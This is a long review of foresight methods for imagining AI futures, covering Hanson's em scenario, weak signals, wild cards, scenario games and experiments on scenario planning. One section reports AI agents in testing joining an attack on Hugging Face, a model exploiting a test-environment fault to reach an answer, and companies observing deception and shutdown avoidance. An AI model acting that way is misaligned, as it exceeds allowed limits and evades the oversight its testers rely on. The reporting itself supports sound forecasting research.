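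Hanson could make his predictions about ageing, love, religion and retirement only because ems have human brains, and his method offers no replacement for those predictions for AIs without them. The blog review adds that the dispute over whether to reward or torture ems makes no sense for a neural network, the kind of program behind language models. Training it to maximise a reward is mathematically the same as training it to minimise a loss, so there is no natural state for an employer to improve or worsen.

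The method then has little to offer on what these systems would pursue. Hanson told Horgan that programmers can write desires directly into a program, while ems inherit theirs. Language models fit neither case, because developers shape their behaviour through training and have to test the result. Whether humans keep their property depends on that result. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan expects people to remain in charge of politics and business as long as AI systems are psychologically robot-like. Hanson's hope for human retirees relied on ems having social ties to them and sharing their legal and financial systems. AI systems without human motives would lack those ties, so people who expect to live on their investments would need another reason to think their investments are safe.

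## Wild cards, weak signals and deliberately implausible scenarios

Hanson chose a technology that existing theory could handle, so the people in his scenario are fairly familiar. Other futurists start from whatever fits their expectations least. They collect odd events that have already happened, imagine very unlikely shocks, and have devised games that make it hard to write an ordinary scenario.

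### Four terms for surprises

The strategist Igor Ansoff developed the idea of weak signals after the 1970s oil crisis. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, recalls that people had blamed earlier corporate crises on a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. Yet most of the firms the oil crisis caught unprepared had such systems. He wanted firms to start responding while their information about a threat was still vague.

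The Finnish futurist Elina Hiltunen describes a weak signal as the first symptom of a change that may become important. *Weak signals from the future* (2025), a guide from Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, draws on her definition and adds that a weak signal has already happened but seems strange, ridiculous or outrageous to the observer. A wild card, by contrast, is an event that may never happen. John Petersen, whose book *Out of the Blue* shaped how futurists use the term, defined it by low probability and high impact.

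The terms "tail risk" and "black swan" come from the study of risk. A tail risk lies at the extreme end of an estimated range of outcomes, so identifying one requires data or a model. "Black swan" is Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for an event that has an extreme impact, that nothing in people's experience pointed to, and that they later explain as if it had been predictable. The examples in this table are invented.

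| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | A strange event that has happened and may be the start of a larger change | A village bakery lets an AI system sign its contracts |
| Wild card | A possible event with a low probability and a high impact | Every large country bans AI from offices within a month |
| Tail risk | An extreme outcome within an estimated range | An insurer sees a 1 per cent chance that AI faults will cost it a billion euros this year |
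| Black swan | A high-impact event that people had not considered | None in advance, because anyone who names one has considered it |

Each wild card is unlikely, but the chance that at least one on a long list will happen can be high. If a planner lists 200 independent wild cards, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens that year is about 63 per cent. She can't prepare for all 200, but she should expect to be surprised fairly often.

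*Wild Cards*, an essay on fast, unanticipated events that shake the world, finds few in the past century and names the stock market crash of 1929 as probably the last. One reason, Hiltunen (2006) suggests in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, is that many supposed wild cards were gradual changes that most people had not noticed. The futurist Oliver Markley makes a similar point about global warming, which experts found credible long before the public did. If they are right, some wild cards have weak signals that someone scanning for them could find beforehand.

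### Collecting and rating weak signals

Sitra divides the work into three stages. A group first defines its topic, chooses participants and decides how to record its findings. It then searches varied sources. Finally, it interprets each signal, for example by asking what would happen if the signal became mainstream and how that would upset the organisation's plans. For the bakery, the group might ask who would be liable if most small firms let AI systems sign for them.

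In *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning*, Hiltunen (2010) asked futurists where they find weak signals, and they valued their personal contacts most. She also imagines two organisations. In one, every employee sends in photographs of new things, and the motto starts, "Tell us the freakiest thing you can find". In the other, managers gather signals just before strategy meetings, keep them secret and use them to justify their decisions. The second organisation would learn little, because nobody there is looking for evidence that its decisions are wrong.

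Software can search more widely. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes a project that used machine learning to sort thousands of scientific papers on governing the high seas into themes. The researchers built scenarios on these themes and wrote them as short science fiction stories. The report advises users to check such results against the sources, since AI tools can make people think they understand more than they do. Sorting by theme can also miss weak signals, because a theme consists of many similar papers and the first sign of a change may appear in only one.

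Scanners then have to decide how seriously to take each signal. Ansoff rated a signal's strength by how much a firm knows, on a scale with five levels. A finance ministry worried about its income tax could apply his scale like this:

| Level | What the organisation knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something is changing | Officials hear that AI is unsettling office work |
| 2 | Where the change comes from | AI systems are taking over bookkeeping |
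| 3 | What form the threat or opportunity takes | Bookkeepers are leaving payrolls, and tax from their wages is falling |
| 4 | How it could respond | The ministry has drafted a tax on land and energy |
| 5 | What its response would achieve | Economists can estimate the revenue from the new tax |

At the first level, the ministry would only keep watching. As it learned more, it would reduce its dependence on income tax, and only later would it adopt a full plan. Ansoff's procedure for sorting issues is similar. Managers drop issues with a minor impact and rate the rest by signal strength and urgency. They may then keep monitoring an issue, leave it for the next planning cycle, start a priority project or, when the signal is weak, commit resources gradually. This is sensible, because an organisation that responds to a false alarm at an early level has committed little. Hiltunen finds the procedure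 too mechanical, however, and notes that Ansoff gives no practical example of a firm using it.

A signal also has to get past people's expectations. Ansoff described three filters that can block it. The surveillance filter is the set of sources and methods an organisation uses, the mentality filter is its managers' past experience, and the power filter is senior managers keeping unwelcome news from affecting decisions. The ministry might read only official statistics, dismiss the bakery as a joke, or have a minister who has just promised that income tax is safe. Adding more sources would help only with the first filter.

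Researchers still disagree about what a weak signal is. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, a systematic review, calls for a clearer concept and finds too little research on how to analyse collected signals. In *Contextualising weak signals*, Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020) object that most theories describe a signal growing steadily into a trend and leave out the observer's position. That position matters because a notary may find an AI system that signs contracts outrageous, while a programmer may find it ordinary.

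Some definitions of a weak signal make scanning look more reliable than it is. The French futurist Michel Godet defined a weak signal as a barely perceptible factor that will become a strong trend. That definition rules out false alarms, because a strange event that leads nowhere was never a weak signal. With Sitra's definition, a scanner can call a strange event a weak signal on the day she finds it, and later count how many of her signals came to nothing.

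### Games and rules that force strangeness

Horizon scanners can only find changes that have already begun. The futurist Wendy Schultz argues for also considering "crazy futures" that planners would normally reject. She says people's sense of what is plausible comes from the world they know, so it is a poor guide when that world is changing quickly. In the *Journal of Futures Studies*, Blagovesta Nikolova and Mariana Todorova similarly defend images of the future that politicians usually dismiss as remote possibilities.

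A group that has permission to be crazy may still not know where to start. Candy and Watson (2015), in *The Thing From The Future*, solve this problem with a card game for one to six players. The deck has four suits:

- Arc: one of Dator's four futures, at a distance of between a few years and a millennium.
- Terrain: a topic or place, such as childhood, insects or the Moon.
- Object: the thing to imagine, such as a law, a snack or a monument.
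- Mood: how it might feel to come across the object, such as nostalgia or dread.

Each player receives a dozen cards. Players take turns laying them down until the table has one card from each of the four suits, then each silently writes a description of an object that fits all four cards. Whoever wrote the group's favourite idea wins the cards. The deck allows more than 3.7 million combinations, so players rarely have a ready answer. UNESCO and UN Global Pulse's *Thing from the Future* (2023), a 90-minute adaptation, calls combining cards in this way "forced combination".

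One possible draw is "Discipline, a generation", "Work", "Passport" and "Embarrassment". A player who also has to include AI might write:

> In 2051, AI systems do nearly every job better than people can. Every adult still owes the town 200 hours of work a year, because the council thinks that people who never do a job can't judge whether a machine does it well. An AI inspector stamps each shift in a work passport, which most people show only to the person they are about to marry. A red stamp means a machine had to redo the job.

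This scenario has no wages or employers, but it explains why people still work. It also raises the question of how people will keep the skills they need to check AI systems that do their jobs, which planners could study now. For example, a hospital could test how well its doctors read scans when the software is switched off. But the scenario doesn't explain why town councils and marriage survive, and the passport survives because it was on the card. Many Object cards name ordinary things such as T-shirts and postcards, so the novelty comes more from the combination of cards than from the individual cards.

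Players also have habits that the cards do not remove. In a comment on Candy's 2015 blog post about the game, a teacher in Finland reports that students kept returning to dark humour, superficial realism and touching abstraction. Candy replies that noticing such habits is one of the main benefits of playing. He also explains that four cards were hard to combine, and players often ignored the mood or treated it as an afterthought, so the second edition has only three suits. *Collapse Rings Many Changes*, from the Association of Professional Futurists, attributes the large number of catastrophe films to the drama of collapse. A game in which the favourite idea wins may encourage drama for the same reason.

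A stricter exercise could reject any scenario that changes fewer than three of the five features that the baseline scenario keeps from the present: wages, firms, states, human patients and human-paced change. The work passport clearly changes only wages and firms, so its author would have to revise it. She might decide that the machines change their methods every week, so that no job stays the same long enough for anyone to master. This would change the pace of life and undermine the council's reason for the 200 hours, which she would then have to rethink.

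The group should not require too many features to change. If each of the five features independently has an 80 per cent chance of lasting until 2045, a rule that demands at least three changes has about a 94 per cent chance of excluding the real 2045. In practice, several features may well change together, since a society without wages would probably also have different firms and taxes. Writers can also easily satisfy the rule with superficial changes. The group can prevent this by counting a change only if the writer gives a reason for it and shows how it affects something else in the scenario.

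### Whether a plausibility test discards true futures

The argument for strange scenarios has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Later worlds often looked absurd beforehand.
2. People judge plausibility by what is familiar.
3. A plausibility test therefore discards some futures that will come true.

Dator's half-joking law that useful ideas about the future should appear ridiculous expresses the first premise. In a list that Hiltunen quotes, the consultant Bryan Coffman describes weak signals as "often scoffed at by other people who 'know'". Graham Molitor, who studied how public policy changes, thought that change begins with novel or bizarre events that go largely unnoticed. These observations are believable, but they come from looking back at ideas that succeeded, and hardly anyone remembers the ridiculous ideas that failed.

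The research that Derbyshire and colleagues gathered gives the second premise better support. *How Plausibility Shapes the Futures We Can Imagine* summarises a 2021 paper by Nele Fischer and Sascha Dannenberg, who go further and argue that plausibility limits which futures people think of at all. If they are right, a group loses some futures before anyone can vote on them, even without a strict rule such as the unanimity some futures wheels require.

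The conclusion follows from these premises, but some people wrongly infer from it that an absurd scenario is more likely to come true than an ordinary one. In an invented example, a group writes 1,000 scenarios and 10 come true. Eight of those 10 looked absurd beforehand, but so did 900 of the 990 that proved false. About 0.9% of the absurd scenarios therefore came true, compared with about 2.2% of the ordinary ones.

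| | Came true | Proved false | Total | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked absurd | 8 | 900 | 908 | 0.9% |
| Looked ordinary | 2 | 90 | 92 | 2.2% |

Dator's law fits these results, because eight of the ten true scenarios (80 per cent) looked absurd and a plausibility test would have discarded them. Yet an ordinary scenario was more than twice as likely to come true as an absurd one, because an even larger share of the false scenarios (91 per cent) looked absurd. Writing strange scenarios widens the range of futures considered, but a scenario's strangeness is not evidence that it will come true.

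The comparison depends on how many of the false scenarios looked absurd. If only 700 had, 1.1 per cent of the absurd scenarios would have come true, compared with 0.7 per cent of the ordinary ones. Nobody has counted this for real scenarios, but the first set of numbers seems closer to the truth because absurd futures are easy to invent.

The best argument for studying absurd scenarios is that they may be more worth a planner's effort even if they are less likely to come true, because her colleagues have probably prepared for the ordinary ones already. Suppose that preparing for a scenario that comes true is worth 50 times the cost of studying it if it looked ordinary, and 200 times if it looked absurd. With the numbers in the table, studying ordinary scenarios returns about 1.1 times its cost, and studying absurd ones returns about 1.8 times.

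Scenario planners disagree about what should replace a plausibility test. In a 2014 article, Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin treat plausibility and probability as separate standards with different histories. They also suggest judging scenario work by whether it makes people usefully uncomfortable and reveals what they do not know. Discomfort is a reasonable sign that a scenario has challenged someone, but a frightening scenario with no explanation can also cause it.

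Barnett and colleagues cite the same article for the more conventional advice that scenarios should be plausible and internally consistent. Their review left out papers on entirely fictional technologies, such as ones that manipulate time or dreams. This exclusion is sensible in a review of emerging technologies, but it means the review can't show what researchers learn from impossible ones.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's term "plausibility squared" helps separate plausibility from consistency. It refers to judgements about what is plausible within an imagined world that is itself only more or less plausible as a successor to the present one. Nordmann thinks the second layer makes the concept even harder to apply. Asking about the two layers separately is still useful, because someone who rejects the imagined world outright never examines what might happen within it. A reader may find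 it implausible that people will live without wages in 2051, yet agree that a town without wages might introduce compulsory work.

A group can therefore write its scenarios first, however strange, and then remove those whose parts contradict each other. If, for example, this check removes 600 of the 900 absurd-looking scenarios that are false and one of the eight that are true, seven of the remaining 307 come true. That is 2.3 per cent, slightly better than the rate for ordinary scenarios before any check. The actual benefit depends on how well people can spot contradictions in a world they have never seen.

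### Science fiction as prediction

Fiction writers have been producing strange scenarios for much longer than planners have, and some analysts think their record is good. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that science fiction "has demonstrated predictive value for discontinuous change". They give examples of ideas that appeared in fiction before they became real: cyberspace, social media that everyone uses, and the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time and attention.

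Three successes don't establish predictive value, because Sarma and colleagues don't count the misses. Fiction from the same decades also contained colonies on the Moon, telepathy and household robots by the year 2000. If three of a thousand imagined changes closely matched later events, a reader who believed all of them would have been wrong 99.7 per cent of the time. The three examples are also vague enough to match in hindsight. "Cyberspace" matches partly because people took the word from William Gibson's stories of the 1980s and applied it to the networks that followed.

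A fair test of science fiction's predictions would sample stories at random instead of starting with the ones that came true. Researchers could draw 200 stories from the 1980s and list the changes each describes, along with those in non-fiction forecasts from the same years. Readers who did not know which changes came from fiction could then judge which had happened, and the researchers could compare the two success rates. Fiction might still do well on discontinuous change, which trend extrapolation misses because it assumes that trends continue.

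Sarma and colleagues also make the more modest claim that fiction may help decision-makers develop an intuition for possibilities that quantitative models struggle to capture. That claim doesn't depend on fiction having a record of correct predictions. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a paper on what any general intelligence must be able to do, follows a similar principle. It takes ideas from stories, for example by connecting Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", about a library that holds every possible book, with the problem of how symbols get their meaning. The paper then relies on independent lines of research to decide whether an idea holds, and no step of its argument rests on a story.

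### Earlier signs of the attack on Hugging Face

Weak signals need the same kind of count. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR described the attack in an independent investigation published in August. A planner would want to know whether earlier reports contained signs of it.

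In September 2024, OpenAI's safety report on its o1-preview model described a hacking exercise in which the target had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test environment and used it to get the answer anyway. The event fits Sitra's definition of a weak signal because it had already happened and seemed odd. Someone scanning for weak signals could have asked what would happen if such behaviour became common, and imagined agents that leave the limits of a test to complete it. They could not have learned from the report when this would happen or whom it would affect.

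Another early report is harder to classify. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, attracted wide attention. Sarma and colleagues recount that security researchers then found people had directed much of the activity. If a scanner had filed Moltbook under "agents acting without human direction", it would have been largely a false alarm, but if she had filed it under "large numbers of agents in contact with each other", she might now claim it as an early sign of the July attack. She should therefore write down what each signal is supposed to point to before she knows the outcome.

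Such reports are easy to find after July 2026, because anyone who knows the outcome knows what to look for. It is harder to know how many equally strange reports led nowhere, and nobody appears to have published a count. AI companies regularly describe odd behaviour in tests, including deception, attempts to avoid being switched off and peculiar conversations between copies of the same model. If a scanner had collected 200 such reports by June 2026 and two of them pointed to the attack, 1 per cent of her signals would have been useful for that event. Others might have pointed to different events, or might still do so.

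Researchers could test how well people recognise weak signals by choosing a cut-off date, such as 1 March 2026, and collecting every report of strange behaviour by AI agents that was public by then. People who had not followed the later news would rate each report's importance and state what the behaviour might lead to within a year. The researchers would then compare these judgements with what happened. The test would still miss incidents that companies had not disclosed by the cut-off date, which may include the strongest warnings.

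## Experiments on whether scenario methods change judgement

In scenario planning, an organisation writes several scenarios and judges its decisions in each of them. Shell's success with the method in the 1973 oil crisis drew other companies' attention, and 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using it by 1981. Researchers were much slower to test it. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether it influences managers' judgement, all with students. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, searched more widely and found several others, the oldest from 1987, but only 16 of the 748 documents in her search met her criteria. Practitioners have at least 23 ways of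 creating scenarios, and Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, note that researchers have tested few of them.

Crawford's review also shows why the results are hard to compare. Students typically took part in a laboratory for a day or less, while professionals did so at work, often over about three months. If professionals respond differently, the reason could be their experience, the setting or the extra time. Most of the studies had no control group. Every publication reported at least one effect, so studies that found none may not have been published.

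### Confidence

Two of the student experiments reached opposite conclusions about confidence. In Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), MBA students estimated figures for issues they had chosen, such as a profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each estimate. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Schoemaker had no control group, so a few more days' thought about the same issues might have widened the ranges too.

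In *Confidence and uncertainty in judgmental forecasting* (1996), Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate for five dates up to 50 years ahead. Four groups first read at least one paragraph-long scenario, and a control group read none. The students who had read scenarios rated themselves more confident, on a nine-point scale, than those who had not.

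Part of the contradiction comes from the measurements. A rating records how sure people are of their best estimate, while a range records how far wrong they think it could be. Crawford reports that the students in Kuhn and Sniezek's study gave wider ranges after reading a high and a low scenario, even though scenarios had made them more confident in their estimates. A student can feel surer that 10 billion is the best estimate of a future population and also see more clearly how it could be 7 or 13 billion.

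The ranges also moved in opposite directions, as Crawford's comparison shows.

| Scenarios used | Schoemaker's students | Kuhn and Sniezek's students |
|---|---|---|
| One | Wider ranges | Narrower ranges |
| A high one and a low one | Narrower ranges | Wider ranges |

Crawford points to several differences that could explain this. Schoemaker's students had a week, mostly wrote their own scenarios and looked one to five years ahead. Kuhn and Sniezek's students had less than 45 minutes, read scenarios they were given and looked 10 to 50 years ahead. Schoemaker thought his students' ranges narrowed because they did not believe their own extreme scenarios. If he was right, a group that writes two extreme futures for AI might dismiss both and become more confident in something ordinary in between.

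In a later experiment by Önkal and colleagues (2013), students made short-term forecasts in a two-hour session, with or without scenarios. Those with scenarios were more confident, expecting fewer surprises. Optimistic scenarios also raised their best-case forecasts, and pessimistic ones lowered their worst-case forecasts.

Researchers also disagree about why scenarios have any effect. Schoemaker suggested that the conjunction fallacy explains it. This is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. A manager who writes a detailed story in which her firm's market share falls to 5 per cent may start to believe that figure and widen her range to include it. Derbyshire and colleagues argued that the evidence was increasingly against this explanation, because they had not replicated Schoemaker's finding in their own experiment, and neither had Phadnis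 and colleagues.

Schoemaker objected to this use of the field experiments. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) replied, agreeing that he had never directly tested the conjunction fallacy as the cause, but saying that they had described the weight of the evidence and not claimed a refutation. His objection has some merit, because the transport experts whom Phadnis and colleagues studied read existing scenarios and rated their confidence in recommendations. They wrote no stories and gave no ranges, so the field experiments can't show whether writing a story widens a range. The unsuccessful replication by Derbyshire and colleagues is more relevant to that question.

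### Transport experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports. Each expert first answered an online questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment, given a 30-year planning horizon, and how sure they were. The experts then read one of three or four scenarios and discussed it at a workshop with others who had read the same one. Each divided 100 points among the investments according to their usefulness in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The experts then answered the questionnaire again, and did so once more after the groups had compared their results.

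Many recommendations changed after the workshops, but average confidence hardly did, so measuring only average confidence would have missed the changes. At an ocean port, experts changed their recommendation, their confidence in it or both in 69.5 per cent of 285 judgements. Some became more confident and others less, so average confidence moved only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. At a state transport department, support for the investments fell from 80 to 73 per cent of judgements, while the distribution of confidence did not change significantly.

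The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes favoured it, compared with 47 per cent of all changes. When the group considered an investment wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes went against it, compared with 53 per cent of all changes. However, the experts themselves had voted on which investments were useful or wasteful, so the result may partly show that people answered a questionnaire consistently with a vote they had just cast.

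Experts who began with complete certainty changed 37 per cent of their judgements after one scenario, about half the average rate of 71 per cent. Scenarios may therefore do less to change the minds of people who are sure the future will resemble the present. However, the scale exaggerates the difference, because experts who are already certain cannot become more certain when a scenario supports their view.

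In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between rigid and flexible ways of investing. The share of choices for the most rigid option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while a more flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent. Preparing for several futures is a good reason to want flexibility, but none of the three workshops had a control group, so a day's discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical tests also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although each expert contributed about 13 pairs, which probably made the results look more certain than they were.

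### Framing bias

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently between the same options when their wording changes. The standard example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people (72 per cent) chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

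Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias. According to Crawford, the students worked for a day under a facilitator, and the experiment compared full scenario planning with a shortened version, traditional strategic planning and no planning method. The full process reduced the bias more than the shortened version, which may have been no better than no method. Scenario planning may reduce framing bias because people who have worked through several good and bad outcomes depend less on how someone else describes a choice.

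This is one of the better designs in the field because it included both a control group and a rival method. Its second finding, that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional tools did, is weaker because the students rated that quality themselves. They could have been more satisfied with decisions that were no better.

The result also gives only limited support to reframing, because resisting a frame in this experiment means recognising that two descriptions refer to the same choice, whereas a group using causal layered analysis changes the description to find different choices. A student who sees that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome may still never ask why income should depend on a job.

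### Probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported several scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on how well experts forecast politics. In two of them, according to Crawford, professionals gave probabilities for a country's future before and after imagining how it might improve, deteriorate or go on much as expected. Most groups still considered the expected course the most likely, but they raised the probabilities of improvement and deterioration. Specialists on the country raised them more than "dilettantes", Tetlock's term for professionals working outside their speciality.

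Only one of these outcomes can happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. If people raise two of them without lowering the third by the same amount, the total becomes too high. Invented figures show the problem:

| Outcome | Before | After | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country goes on as expected | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| It improves | 20% | 35% | 28% |
| It deteriorates | 20% | 40% | 32% |
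| Total | 100% | 125% | 100% |

Tetlock's explanation is that detail makes an outcome easier to imagine, and people mistake this ease for probability. He found the same error in judgements about the past. When experts considered separate ways history could have gone differently, their probabilities added up to more than the probability they gave the whole set.

Dividing each figure by the total, as in the last column, makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent but doesn't necessarily correct the forecast. If the first column was right, the expected score under Brier's original version for several outcomes worsens from 0.56 to 0.63 after the exercise, and rescaling only brings it back to 0.62. But if the real chances were 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the experts had been too sure of the expected course, and the exercise and rescaling together would improve their expected score from 0.72 to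 0.66. The inflated total shows that the experts made a mistake in their reasoning, but not which of their probabilities was wrong.

Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many. The foxes were usually better forecasters, yet the scenario exercises inflated their probabilities more than the hedgehogs'. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that, after events that surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59 per cent of the amount required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent. The openness that helps foxes learn from real events may also lead them to give imagined ones too much weight.

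A group that spends a day imagining Dator's four futures should be careful with the probabilities it assigns at the end. Participants who judge each future separately could easily give all four a 40 per cent chance, for a total of 160 per cent. Asking for the four probabilities together would expose the error, though the group would still have to decide which ones to lower.

Detailed imagination can also reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to recall having expected whatever actually happened. In another of Tetlock's exercises, experts made five-year forecasts and later had to recall them. Crawford reports that the bias seemed to weaken after the experts had imagined other ways events could have turned out. Someone who has just worked out how a government might have survived finds it easier to remember having expected it to survive.

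### Accuracy

Very few experiments compared forecasts with what happened. In the oldest one in Crawford's review, by Schnaars and Topol (1987), students and corporate planners made forecasts for up to 11 years ahead. Some read several scenarios first, and others read none. The researchers then told them how far off they had been. Those who had read scenarios were no more accurate and no less surprised by their errors, though they had been more confident. Surprise increased mainly when the market was unstable.

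Schnaars and Topol's scenarios raised confidence without improving accuracy, so a forecaster who trusted one would have been less prepared for an error. But the participants only read scenarios. A planner who spends weeks building her own might learn more about what drives a market, but the study did not test this.

The Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Tetlock, ran a more demanding test. It recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament on world politics in the early 2010s and measured the accuracy of their probabilities with Brier scores. Some volunteers received scenario training, which taught them to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Others received probability training, which taught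 them to look for comparable past cases and to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels. A third group received no training.

The project's main published results attribute improved accuracy to probability training, teamwork and putting the best forecasters together, but not to scenario training. This counts against the idea that considering more futures is enough to make people better forecasters. It is weaker evidence about exercises intended to free people from the present, because the scenario training included a warning against predicting too much change. That warning suits tournament questions, which mostly concerned events within about a year, when things usually stay as they are. Nobody has had time to run such a test on forecasts for 20 years ahead.

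The tournament also cannot show how useful scenarios are for decisions. A transport agency that chooses a more flexible investment after a workshop may benefit even if its forecasts are no better. Phadnis and colleagues mention a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but they point out that successful companies may be more likely to use it.

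### Resemblance to the present

Crawford sorted the measures in her 16 publications into 11 kinds, including confidence, surprise, uncertainty, framing and hindsight. None measures how closely a scenario resembles the present. In several studies, participants reported how they made decisions or saw their organisation. In two of these, professionals described themselves as more intuitive and less rational after a workshop. Such answers show that people felt their thinking had changed, but someone can feel more intuitive and still imagine a future full of familiar firms and jobs.

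The most direct evidence on what people put in their scenarios comes from a small study by Ron Bradfield (2008), which Crawford also reviews. Four groups of five or six students built scenarios with a facilitator. They relied largely on recent, heavily covered news events and resisted the facilitator's encouragement to consider more extreme outcomes, as familiarity bias would lead one to expect, even though the exercise was meant to counter that bias. But with about 20 students and no comparison group, Bradfield could not tell whether they would have been even more conventional without the method.

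In 2025, Derbyshire and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to measure how far people's estimates will move from a known figure. Participants considered either deaths from further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the British housing market. They saw a diagram of forces that might affect the outcome and gave a low and a high extreme value for it. The researchers asked one group for values that were extreme "yet still probable", another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" ones, and compared how widely each group's estimates ranged.

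People asked for probable and plausible values gave similar answers, and a follow-up analysis found that they understood the two words in much the same way. People asked for surprising values went further. The complexity of the diagram made no difference. The similarity between the probable and plausible answers weakens a common defence of scenario planning, that replacing probability with plausibility stretches people's thinking. The results also suggest that facilitators could improve the method by changing one word and asking for surprising values instead of plausible ones.

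It is less remarkable that people required to give surprising numbers give more extreme ones. The experiment also varied how much of something there would be, not whether it would exist. For example, a group considering the baseline scenario might say that 40 per cent is a plausible low figure for the share of adults living mainly on wages in 2045, and that 10 per cent is a surprising one. The second figure is further from today's, but both figures still rest on the assumption that wages are the thing to count.

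What people read before an exercise also affects what they imagine. Crawford wrote high-threat and low-threat descriptions of the same organisation, such as a zoo or a confectionery company. Even small changes in the information biased several kinds of thinking during scenario planning. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning*, a later summary of this research with managers, executives and postgraduates, reports that the descriptions could dramatically alter participants' view of the future and the scenarios they developed. Crawford acknowledges that she had no neutral description as a control, so she could not separate the effect of the high-threat version from that of the low-threat one. Still, two groups using the same method could write very different AI scenarios if only one had read about a cyberattack that morning.

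Some researchers therefore want to adapt the method to people's biases. In *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes*, Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke (2020) consider whether each bias helps or hinders a scenario process and recommend changes to the method accordingly. For example, a vivid story might help a group take a neglected future seriously but mislead it when it estimates probabilities an hour later. The group could instead estimate the probabilities on a different day. The researchers base their recommendations on earlier research and practical experience. They expect these changes to make the method considerably more effective against bias, but have not shown this in an experiment.

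Organisers may also have reasons to keep scenarios close to the present. In an experiment with two groups, Shearer (2013) found support for connecting distant futures to the present so that managers can see why they matter. One group found its scenarios slightly easier to follow and slightly closer to the concerns behind its decisions than the other did. But a group that wants easy-to-follow scenarios may be tempted to keep familiar features such as wages.

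## Whether these methods change the content or accuracy of AI scenarios

Evidence on whether foresight methods change AI scenarios is even thinner than the evidence on scenario planning in general. Govers and colleagues compared futures wheels with free-form brainstorming, but for two AI products rather than a different society. Much of the other evidence consists of people's own accounts of what happened when they used a method.

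### What users of the methods report

Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers and recorded why the researchers used scenarios. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what the people affected by a technology need and value. In 12 papers the aim was to help marginalised groups imagine technology for themselves, in ten to provoke ethical reflection, in ten to anticipate threats, and in five to explore reactions to new devices. Of these aims, ethical reflection, which they take to include questioning norms and imagining other futures, comes closest to countering familiarity bias.

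In 64 per cent of the papers, people without professional expertise helped to write the scenarios or judged them. But those who judged a scenario usually gave their opinion of the technology in it. Barnett and colleagues did not record how often researchers tested the method itself, for instance by giving another group the same task without it. They do quote a participant in a 2024 study who asked why they hadn't thought like this before, and researchers in a 2022 study who wrote that the method had expanded their horizons. Such comments are a good reason to test a method, but people may say the same after any lively discussion.

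Some exercises are too small to separate a technique's effect from the ideas participants arrived with. *AI Future Envisioning with PLACARD* (Tedeschi, Corneli and colleagues, 2024) describes a focus group at a conference in Germany that used a futures-studies technique and a card game. Three attendees took part, with one facilitator in the room and three more online.

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, compared nine kinds of tool for imagining AI futures, in a survey that first appeared in 2019. Five of them show how he weighed their strengths and weaknesses:

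| Tool | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free imagination | Pull towards extremes, little accountability |
| Books from a single discipline | Detailed arguments | Poor predictions |
| Studies across disciplines | A broad view of a complex subject | Groupthink and conservatism |
| Extrapolation of trends | Measurements that few people dispute | Misses feedback and sudden breaks |
| Role-play | People explore a future together | Depends on who is in the room |

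Fiction may help familiar images of AI persist. According to Avin, writers and film-makers tend to give AI a body because audiences follow a robot more easily than a network of programs, and this draws attention away from AI without a body. He based his comparison of the tools on examples he happened to know and did not test them against one another. At the time he knew of no participatory workshops on long-term AI futures, though RAND and CEPS have since held such workshops.

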